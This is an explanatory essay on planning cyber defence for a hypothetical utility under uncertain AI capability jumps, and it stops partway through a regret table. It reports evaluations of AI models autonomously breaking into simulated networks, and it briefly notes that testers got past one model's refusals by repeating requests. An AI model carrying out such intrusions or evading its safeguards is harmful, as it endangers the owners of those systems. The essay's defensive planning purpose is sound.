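# Planning cyber defence for unpredictable jumps in AI capability

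## The planning problem and where the methods come from

Cyber defence planning means deciding how much an organisation should spend on protecting its computer systems, which protections to buy and in what order. Budgets are limited, and many of the stronger measures take months to install. Meanwhile, attackers have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find weaknesses and break in. Their tools may improve steadily or in a capability jump, a rise much larger or earlier than the recent trend implied. Nobody can predict when the next jump will come.

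Consider a hypothetical power and water utility with ordinary office computers and, behind them, control systems that open valves and switch circuits. Its engineers cannot rebuild the whole network at once, because customers need water and power while the work goes on. Suppose the rebuild has a lead time of twelve months from order to working system, and the utility learns of a much stronger attacking tool three months before criminals get it. If it orders the work that day, it is exposed for nine months. If it orders the work today and the jump comes in ten years, it has spent money it needed for its pumps. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter (2026) devoted a February issue to AI-enabled attacks that could shut hospitals and black out cities, so the utility's board has probably read about the threat, but nobody has told the board how likely it is.

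The following terms all bear on timing. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do what the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw. A patch is the software maker's repair, which protects only customers who have installed it. A company that runs control systems may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a patch, so prompt patching does not help against it. Network segmentation divides a network into zones with guarded crossings between them, so that an intruder who gets into the office email cannot reach the control systems. It still limits the damage from a zero-day attack, but it takes far longer to install than a patch. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone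 can download and run it, and the developer can neither withdraw it nor see what people do with it.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Paul Davis of RAND, the American policy research institute, distinguishes two conditions in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). Under normal uncertainty, people understand what they are dealing with and can work out the odds. His example is poker, where a player cannot see the next card but knows what the deck holds. The utility faces plenty of this kind of uncertainty. If its records show how many pumps failed in each of the past twenty years, an engineer can estimate how many spares to keep.

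Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are or what model produces them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines it similarly, and Davis adds doubt about how to value the outcomes. The Delft policy analyst Warren Walker opened his farewell lecture, *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (2011), by quoting John Maynard Keynes on this condition, "We simply do not know." Keynes immediately added that we must still act.

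AI-enabled attack meets both parts of the definition. On the probabilities, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reports that experts do not agree on a single trajectory for AI progress to 2030, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a set of plausible scenarios instead. The model is just as uncertain. Even if the utility knew what next year's AI systems could do, it would not know how much it would lose to attacks, because defenders can use the same systems. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes AI as accelerating both offence and defence, and the net effect on one company's losses depends on who adopts the tools faster.

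Cyber defenders also lacked good probability estimates to begin with. According to *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017), security managers often have only a rough idea of the relative size of the known threats. The utility would therefore be adding a very uncertain forecast of AI to an already uncertain estimate of ordinary crime. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a similar, lasting shortage of information among AI regulators and draws on climate policy, financial regulation and public health for advice.

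### Predicting first and testing plans first

Planners usually gather the evidence into a best estimate of the future and recommend whatever does best in that future. Lempert and colleagues accept this approach when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, it tends to fail through gridlock or overconfidence. In gridlock, the utility's head of security expects a jump next year, its finance director expects one in five years, and they argue about dates instead of choosing defences. In overconfidence, the board settles on three years and buys measures that will be ready by then, but the jump comes in one.

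A single assumption can change the conclusion of a policy analysis. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government backs insurers against very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury wanted to know whether the Act saved taxpayers money. They could not model how much a future Congress might pay uninsured owners after an attack, so they assumed it would pay nothing, and concluded that the Act cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied this figure from nothing to full compensation and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. The Act saved money across a wide range of both, and the two agencies would have reached a different answer had they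 assumed almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the Act. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate, though this is RAND's judgement of its own work.

A security plan can have the same weakness. It might, for instance, assume a fixed attacker lag, the number of months between a capability appearing in the strongest AI models and attackers gaining access to it. A planner may enter "eighteen months" only because the spreadsheet needs a number, and the company then bases its purchases on that figure. Stating the assumption openly does not solve the problem. Davis describes the common practice of showing a policymaker the key assumptions, getting their agreement and then presenting the results. He thinks this is inadequate even when the assumptions are reasonable, because it leaves the policymaker with no hedge against their being wrong.

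The alternative is to run the analysis backwards, as Lempert and colleagues put it. Analysts start with a plan that somebody already favours and look for futures in which it fails. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan that did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about climate, imported water and how well the agency would carry out its projects. In 120 of them the total cost was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate. The plan performed poorly when three of the six uncertain factors RAND varied were unfavourable together: precipitation dropped by a tenth or more, noticeably less of it seeped into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

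The agency found that it could cut the number of failing cases from 120 to about 30 by keeping the same early projects but checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and changing the plan when the gap grew too wide. It chose this approach and added some recycling and storage, which brought the number to 25. The original 120 failures in 200 cases measure how much of the range of assumptions the plan could not cope with, and the count would have changed if the analysts had drawn the range differently. It is not a 60 per cent chance of failure, because nobody knew how likely each case was.

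Defenders should use any better forecasts they can get, but they should not delay decisions to wait for them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as managing uncertainty through the choice of action, without relying on science to remove all of it first.

### Regret, robust decision making and adaptive pathways

Comparison by regret comes from statistics. In 1950 Abraham Wald proposed that a statistician without probabilities to work with should choose the course whose worst result was least bad. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought this absurdly pessimistic if "result" meant the bare outcome. He applied the rule instead to the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best available choice would have yielded there. That gap is now called regret, and choosing the plan whose largest regret is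 smallest is called minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that when one future is a disaster under every plan, Wald's rule lets tiny differences between plans in that future settle the decision, while regret gives weight to the futures in which the choice makes a real difference. Planners call the method "least worst regret", and researchers have proposed it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities.

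Savage himself moved away from minimax regret. In 1954 he showed that a person whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if they held a probability for every future, and by 1961 he regarded the minimax approach to statistics as a failure. Anderson and Zachary conclude more generally that any rule without probabilities will, in some circumstances, break some condition that looks reasonable. This is a serious objection, and a single owner who is willing to bet on the date of the next capability jump may do better to use explicit probabilities. But Savage's 1951 review also contains the best defence of minimax regret for an organisation. When several people must act together but hold different opinions, the rule offers a compromise that does not go very badly against anyone's opinion. The utility's board, its regulator and its insurer are in that position, so a procedure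 that does not require them to agree on a date would be useful to them.

Robust decision making, or RDM, grew out of arguments at RAND about computer models. In the early 1980s RAND had elaborate simulations of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982 and a British fleet set out on a two-month voyage to retake them, sceptics invited the modellers to predict the war. They declined, saying that the models were for insight. That answer took about a decade to become a method. By the early 1990s computers were cheap enough to run a model many times under different assumptions, and RAND's analysts had realised that even models that predict badly could be used to find the conditions under which a plan fails. RDM combined this with earlier work on testing the assumptions behind US Army plans after the Cold War. Its purpose is to find a plan that does acceptably in most futures,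 even if another plan does better in the expected one. Davis illustrates this with two strategies that an analyst could not tell apart by looking only at the standard case, because both succeed there. When two uncertain factors move away from their standard values, one strategy soon fails, while the other keeps working over a much larger range of values.

Adaptive pathways come from Dutch and British flood planning, where the forecasts kept changing. In 2006 the Netherlands received new national climate scenarios, and water managers had to revise plans based on the old ones. Some of them began to ask how far the sea would have to rise before a dike no longer gave enough protection. That level is the dike's tipping point. A new climate forecast may change the date at which the sea reaches the tipping point, but not the tipping point itself, so the plan remains usable. The utility could likewise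 ask how quickly attackers would have to turn a published patch into an exploit before monthly patching stopped protecting it. British planners developed similar ideas for the Thames estuary. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) then combined work on watching for signs that a plan needs changing with work on laying out alternative sequences of measures. Its worked example was long-term water management in the Rhine Delta, and the Dutch government's Delta Programme has since adopted the approach.

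### How far the methods have reached cyber defence

Little published work applies these methods to AI-enabled attacks. The closest attempts are proposals and mathematical models. *Prescriptive Analytics-based Robust Decision-making Model for Cyber Disaster Risk Reduction* (Ponnoly, Puthenveetil and D'Urso, 2024) outlines a version of RDM for cyber disasters and notes that reliable inputs are hard to get. It suggests using predictive analytics to supply them, which brings back some of the dependence on prediction that RDM's inventors wanted to avoid.

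Among regret-based methods, the closest work is *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026), which models a defender who must spread its reliance over several encryption algorithms without knowing the attacker's budget. The defender could plan for the strongest conceivable attacker, but that can be more conservative than necessary. Minimax regret instead picks a mixture of algorithms that stays close to the best choice for each plausible budget. An unknown budget is a reasonable stand-in for an unknown level of AI capability, but the paper's results come from theorems and optimisation and provide no evidence of how well a security team would do with the method.

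AI governance research has borrowed a little more of the vocabulary. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes testing AI companies' safety policies against many futures and creating a public registry where companies, infrastructure operators and governments would file if-then plans in advance. Nobody has yet tried such a registry. A forum series titled *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* teaches the modelling tools to AI governance researchers.

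For cyber defenders, the case for these methods rests mostly on the similarity between the problems, as there is no record of tested practice. The problems differ in at least two ways. AI capability can jump, while the sea rises slowly. Attackers also adapt to defences, which the sea does not, so an attacker who meets a well-defended office network will look for another way in. Anderson and Zachary assume, for simplicity, that the planner's decision does not alter the scenarios, and a defender who copies their calculation unchanged also adopts that assumption.

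With those reservations, the three families fit together into one procedure:

1. Establish how fast AI hacking ability has changed and how well forecasters have anticipated it. This gives the range of futures that the plan has to face.
2. Write down the available plans, a handful of futures and the loss for each pairing, and compare the plans by regret.
3. Run the better plans through a much larger number of futures and find the conditions that break each one.
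4. Buy now the no-regret measures, which leave the defender better off in every future considered, and the low-regret ones, which cost little where they turn out not to be needed.
5. Arrange the remaining measures in alternative sequences, using the tipping point of each to show where the next must take over.
6. Choose signposts, the quantities or events to watch, and fix for each a trigger point, the value at which a prepared measure starts. The trigger has to come early enough to cover the measure's lead time.
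7. Work out what to do if a jump or a change of tactics outruns the plan, settle who watches the signposts and who may spend the money, and rehearse the response.

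## How fast AI hacking ability changes and how well it has been forecast

Planners who cannot predict when AI capability will next jump still need some idea of how large and sudden jumps can be. Most of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the strongest AI models before and after release. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses on protecting themselves.

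### Measuring hacking ability in hours of expert work

AISI keeps a collection of self-contained hacking exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. An exercise's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the others. A model's time horizon is the length of exercise it would complete 80 per cent of the time, which AISI works out by running the model on the whole collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

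Each attempt has a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The cap makes results comparable between models tested months apart, but it lowers their scores. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulations, and thinks recent models would do even better with more. An attacker willing to pay for more computing can therefore expect a model to do better than its time horizon suggests.

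AISI fits an exponential curve through the best models at each date and summarises the pace of progress as a doubling time. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. With a doubling time of D months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over t months, so the revision matters to anyone planning two years ahead. In two years, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about two hours if it doubled every 8 months, and to about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months.

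Both curves rose too slowly. In April 2026 two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed far above them. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes just under five doublings, which at 4.7 months each would have taken until August 2027. Mythos Preview was solving eight-hour exercises within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, or one doubling every seven weeks. This calculation exaggerates the pace, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, but a planner who had trusted the February estimate would still have prepared far too late.

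The February estimate had looked solid. Leaving out any single model still gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI derived a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. But these checks measure how well a curve fits past data, so they could not have shown that the next two models would depart from it.

The jump also left AISI without tests hard enough to measure the new models. Its collection has only six exercises that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. When a model solves everything, testers cannot tell whether its time horizon is 12 hours or 100, and without the cap they cannot calculate a time horizon at all. AISI could not say whether the two models were a one-off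 jump or the start of a faster trend, so there has been no reliable doubling time to extrapolate since the spring.

### Simulated networks

Short exercises leave out much of what a real attack requires, such as moving between machines, recovering from dead ends and sticking to a plan. AISI tests these abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes stages that include scouting, stealing credentials and reverse-engineering unfamiliar software. AISI planted the weaknesses along the route. Nobody monitors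 the network, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate, so 3 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. Even a low rate would be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and nobody notices the failures, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. Anyone who watches only for new product names would miss the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

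AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network had three separate systems of Windows accounts, for the office, the administrators and the researchers. It also had encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its computers and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. The models started with a network connection but no login, and their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research zone.

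AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), released on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headlines about five hours and $50 describe GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The results support OpenAI's rating of both models at "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. The NCSC responded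 with a call for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Several protections were missing. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had no security team, human or automated, to investigate alerts and remove intruders. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The computers lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach the inner servers without first breaking in from outside.

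The result still matters to the utility despite the router mistake, because criminals often get their first foothold with a stolen password, and the utility already has to assume that somebody will get into its office email. Zero Energy tests what happens after that. The missing security team is a more serious gap, because fifteen hours of experiments on protected servers should give an alert team plenty to notice. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money, better tools or a human partner could improve on it.

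### Where the strongest models still failed

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. The main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is FrontierCyber, which uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let an intruder run commands on the server. But neither model solved any challenge in the Elite group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

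This model also solved Zero Energy in all its completed runs, so "hardened" must mean different things in the two tests. AISI's network followed good practice but lacked some protections that a careful organisation would have turned on, while Irregular's hardest targets had no such gaps. The utility should honestly compare its own defences with both. A company that patches only at planned shutdowns is probably closer to Zero Energy's level of protection, or below it.

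Irregular also measured evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51, although Astra was far ahead on FrontierCyber and more than doubled Sol's score on long attack scenarios. The smallest improvement between the two models was therefore in evasion, which Zero Energy did not test. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the result gives some support to spending on people and tools that monitor the network.

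The FrontierCyber scores should also make planners cautious about predictions of what AI will find hard. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty before testing. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 14 per cent of the Easy challenges, 15 per cent of the Medium and 17 per cent of the Hard, so its success rate barely varied with predicted difficulty below the Elite group. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the Easy group (63 per cent), as the labels would suggest, but it solved more of the Hard group (39 per cent) than of the Medium (30 per cent).

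### The attacker lag

The strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private, monitor use and can ban customers. Attackers who want a capable model without those controls can wait for an open-weight one. In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 of its short exercises and on its ranges. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it found most capable at hacking, came out in June. It matched closed models from February on the exercises and got as far on the ranges as a closed model from November 2025, a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

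Low prices add to the problem. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier closed models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek's model made less progress, but it is cheap enough for an attacker to try against many companies. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who got past the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again.

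If the measured gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, attackers could download a comparable model between March and June 2027. The utility's network rebuild takes twelve months, so if it were ordered in December 2026, it would be ready six to nine months too late. It would still be late even with the longest gap AISI has measured.

The gap may not hold, and it could be wrong in either direction. AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the wait could be longer. It could also be shorter, because downloading an open-weight model is only one way for an attacker to get hold of a capability:

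- Attackers can misuse closed models. The NCSC has found them working through illegal resellers of access, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported. Developers' safeguards limit what these customers can do, but they do not have to wait months to try.
- A thief who copied a closed model's parameters would have the model without its monitoring on the same day.
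- A government with enough money and expertise can build its own. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which dates from May 2025, expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term.

The utility's range of attacker lags should therefore include zero, at least for its most capable enemies. A lag of 4 to 7 months is a fair working assumption for ordinary criminals, as long as the plan does not depend on it.

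### From test scores to real harm

AISI says its evidence does not show how well these capabilities would work against defended, real-world systems. The record of 2026 supports two different readings of how well the scores predict losses.

People who expect serious harm soon can point to how fast AI now finds flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology providers have begun to fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The utility often cannot install such patches quickly, and a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Dave Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, argued in September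 that AI would favour attackers for now because they can use it more freely than defenders can. Defensive systems that act on their own are not yet mature enough to rely on.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking in months rather than years. Sceptics can point out that by late September record numbers of patches had appeared but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In early November officials still reported no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws.

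Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may not conflict, because the first was about use of the newly found flaws and the second was about any attack that used AI. But the rise began in September and the public did not hear of it until late November, which also shows how late defenders learn about harm.

The agency found attackers running cheap open models inside software that automates break-ins, but they exploited nothing new. Their tools were easy to detect, and good basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. A few months earlier, models from four leading developers had reached real systems during security tests, and Martin notes that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

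So far, the visible damage from AI has come from the volume of simple attacks, and the most advanced scores have predicted it poorly. This is some comfort to a company that does the basics well, but it does not rule out a Zero Energy kind of attack once the ability to carry one out becomes cheap. The utility's plan should vary the number of attacks and the skill of attackers separately, because they have not changed together.

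### How forecasters have done

Few people have recorded forecasts of AI hacking ability that can be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the clearest example, a survey for 2025 with 421 participants. One question was about Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, on which the best score at the time was 35 per cent. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62 per cent and the actual score was 82 per cent, so the median forecast predicted a little over half of the rise.

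The forecasters were not generally sceptical about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the other four benchmarks and too high on a third, a test of software repairs. Cybench was the outlier, and Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the low forecasts, based on the participants' written reasons. Some did not extend the existing trend and relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would publish more than what AI could do.

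Some forecasters did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff did particularly well at forecasting Cybench results compared with other participants. The same people overestimated progress on software repairs or on machine-learning research tasks. They seem to have expected fast progress in every area and been right about hacking, so their success gives little reason to think they could predict the next jump.

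A good general record did not help much in an earlier tournament either. The Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, covers three general AI benchmarks, none of them about hacking. Specialists had put the chances of models reaching the scores they did at 21, 25 and 44 per cent. Superforecasters, who have proven records on other questions, had put them at 9, 7 and 20 per cent.

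In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027". Nineteen months later, two Astra models carried out something close to that in the Zero Energy simulation. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" has a fixed meaning of roughly a 25 to 35 per cent chance, so the agency had left real room for the event. It also wrote that "Technical surprise is likely." No known attacker has yet done the same in the wild, so the forecast may still hold for real attacks. But a board that read "unlikely" as "not before 2027" would have bought too little defence.

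The agency has since extended its outlook to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Horne said in November that AI attacks on critical infrastructure were likely by that year, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). That forecast applies directly to the utility, but the board cannot tell from it whether to expect such an attack next spring or two years later.

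Nearly all the recorded forecasts of hacking ability that missed were too cautious, including AISI's two doubling times, the Cybench forecast and the expected life of Zero Energy. A wide range, with more room for fast progress than past trends suggest, is a better response than moving every forecast forward by a fixed amount, because there are few cases and several of them reflect the same handful of models. Warnings of real harm were also premature for much of 2026.

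### Ranges for the plan

The ranges below start from measurements and extend beyond them where results have already surprised experts. The ranges have no assigned probabilities, and the middle of a range is not a best estimate. The slow ends matter too, because the utility would regret an expensive rebuild if AI progress stalled.

| Uncertain quantity | Evidence so far | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
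| Doubling time of the AI time horizon for hacking | 8 months, then 4.7 (AISI); under 2 months across the jump of spring 2026 | 1.5 to 12 months |
| Time until the next capability jump | Two in 2026, in spring and autumn | Any month from now, up to five years |
| Attacker lag | 6 to 10 months in 2025, 4 to 7 in mid-2026 (AISI); no wait for misuse, theft or a state's own model | 0 to 12 months |
| Success rate of one automated attack on an unwatched network | 3 to 6 in 10 on a weak network in spring; every completed run on a stronger one in November | 30 to 100 per cent |
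| Success rate on a watched and fully hardened network | No direct measurement; Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets | From 0 up to the rate for an unwatched network |
| Growth in the number of attacks once attackers have the capability | A "marked rise" since September 2026, with no published figure | No change to tenfold (the upper end is an assumption) |

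## Setting out the choice and comparing plans by regret

The utility now has ranges for the speed of AI progress, the attacker lag and the number of attacks. Its board still has to write down its options and the consequences of a wrong choice. Analysts who use RDM do this with four lists, which they label XLRM.

| List | What goes in it | The utility's entry |
|---|---|---|
| M, measures | What the organisation wants, and how it will count success | Total cost over 36 months: security spending plus losses from attacks |
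| L, levers | What it can do | Basic protections, a second layer of defence, a contract that secures quick delivery |
| X, external uncertainties | What it cannot control | When attackers gain a much stronger capability, and whether anyone sees it coming |
| R, relationships | The model that turns levers and uncertainties into measures | Monthly losses with and without each lever, before and after the capability arrives |

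Goals come first because people who want different things will otherwise argue about forecasts. The utility's finance director measures losses in pounds and its head of operations measures them in hours without water, and each may favour the forecast that suits their measure. The example below counts only pounds to keep the arithmetic short. This hides an important difference, because an expected loss of £0.2m a month could come from steady fraud or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a £200m blackout. A real utility should keep outages as a second measure and repeat the comparison for it.

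Planners should compare whole plans rather than individual levers. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects and two futures. Leaving a project out costs nothing in future A and 4 in future B, while building it costs 3 in A and nothing in B. A planner who considers each project alone builds both, because the worst cost is 3 for building a project and 4 for leaving it out. A planner who considers them together builds only one, because the worst cost is then 4, compared with 6 for building both and 8 for building neither. Similarly, a utility that approved each security product separately could buy too many.

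A quantity belongs under X only if the organisation cannot influence it. The number of attacks is a doubtful case, because attackers react to defences, but the example treats their behaviour as fixed.

### Expected loss and the probabilities it needs

Security economists usually compare plans by expected loss, the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the best-known model of this kind. A company has a set of information to protect, such as a customer list. Attackers try to breach it with probability t, an attempt succeeds with probability v, and a breach costs λ. Without further spending the expected loss is v × t × λ. Spending z on security lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is:

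[v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z

The company should keep spending until the last pound saves one pound of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound reduces that loss by less than the one before. For two broad families of the breach-probability function S, they show that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a hypothetical manufacturer with a database that would cost $100m to lose. The chance of a breach is 20 per cent, so the expected loss is $20m. The first million dollars of spending halves that chance, which cuts the expected loss by $10m. The second million cuts it by $3.3m, the third by $1.7m and the fourth by $1m, which is exactly what it costs, so the company stops at $4m. It also spends $4m on a database of the same value with a 60 per cent chance of a breach,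 but only $3m on one with an 80 per cent chance. This is because the example assumes that spending reduces risk fastest on the most vulnerable systems, so $3m removes nearly all of the risk to that database.

The trade blog ActiveCyber (2026) still calls the model a widely applied benchmark, and it is useful for a company that knows its probabilities. The utility does not know them, and the model takes t as given. The model also has only one period, in which every decision and result happens at once, so it cannot represent an arrival date or a lead time. Gordon and Loeb exclude public assets and catastrophic losses, which rules out much of what a power and water company protects. *Investing in Cybersecurity* also cites papers by Willemson and Hausken in which the 37 per cent ceiling fails under other assumptions about S.

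### The utility's plans and futures

None of the following figures comes from a real company.

- The planning period is 36 months.
- With no new spending, attacks cost the utility an expected £0.2m a month. Once attackers hold the new capability, this rises to £1.2m.
- The basics cost £3m, work immediately and halve both losses, to £0.1m and £0.6m.
- A second layer, which works only on top of the basics, costs £8m and takes six months to install. It holds the loss at £0.1m even after the capability arrives. It is a smaller job than the full network rebuild, which takes twelve months.
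- For a retainer of £1m, paid at the start, a contractor guarantees the six-month delivery whenever the utility places the order. Without the retainer, the utility would have to queue with everyone else after a jump.

The board considers four plans. Under Wait it buys nothing, and under Basics it buys the basics. Under Everything now it buys the basics and orders the second layer on the first day. Under Triggered it buys the basics and the retainer, and orders the second layer only when it sees a signal.

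The comparison covers three futures. In the slow future, the capability does not reach attackers within the 36 months. In the steady future, it reaches them at the end of month 18, and the signal comes early enough for the utility to order six months ahead. A six-month warning is possible but far from certain, given that AISI measured an attacker lag of 4 to 7 months. In the jump future, the capability arrives at the end of month 6 without warning.

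The table adds spending to losses, in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Slow | Steady | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 36 × 0.2 = 7.2 | 18 × 0.2 + 18 × 1.2 = 25.2 | 6 × 0.2 + 30 × 1.2 = 37.2 |
| Basics | 3 + 36 × 0.1 = 6.6 | 3 + 18 × 0.1 + 18 × 0.6 = 15.6 | 3 + 6 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.6 = 21.6 |
| Everything now | 3 + 8 + 36 × 0.1 = 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Triggered | 3 + 1 + 36 × 0.1 = 7.6 | 3 + 1 + 8 + 36 × 0.1 = 15.6 | 3 + 1 + 8 + 30 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.6 = 18.6 |

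The Everything now plan costs the same in every future because the second layer is always ready by the time the capability arrives. In the jump future, Triggered leaves the utility with only the basics for the six months between ordering the second layer and receiving it, and those months cost £3.6m. The second layer saves nothing before the capability arrives and £0.5m a month afterwards, so it takes 16 months to pay for itself, or 18 with the retainer. Basics and Triggered therefore tie in the steady future, where attackers hold the capability for exactly 18 months.

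The monthly losses are averages, so the example still contains probabilities. It leaves them out only for the arrival of the capability, because the utility has no basis for estimating them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) divides the uncertainty in climate policy in the same way. It averages over the measurable uncertainty inside each of 100 models of the climate and the economy, but keeps the models separate because nobody can say how likely each is to be right. The utility's £0.2m figure is based on reasonable records. The £1.2m is much closer to a guess, and so is the claim that the second layer would hold against a capability nobody has seen yet.

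### Comparing the plans by regret

A plan's regret in each future is its total minus the lowest total in that column. The lowest total is £6.6m in the slow future (Basics) and £14.6m in each of the other two (Everything now). The regrets below are in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Slow | Steady | Jump | Largest regret | Largest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
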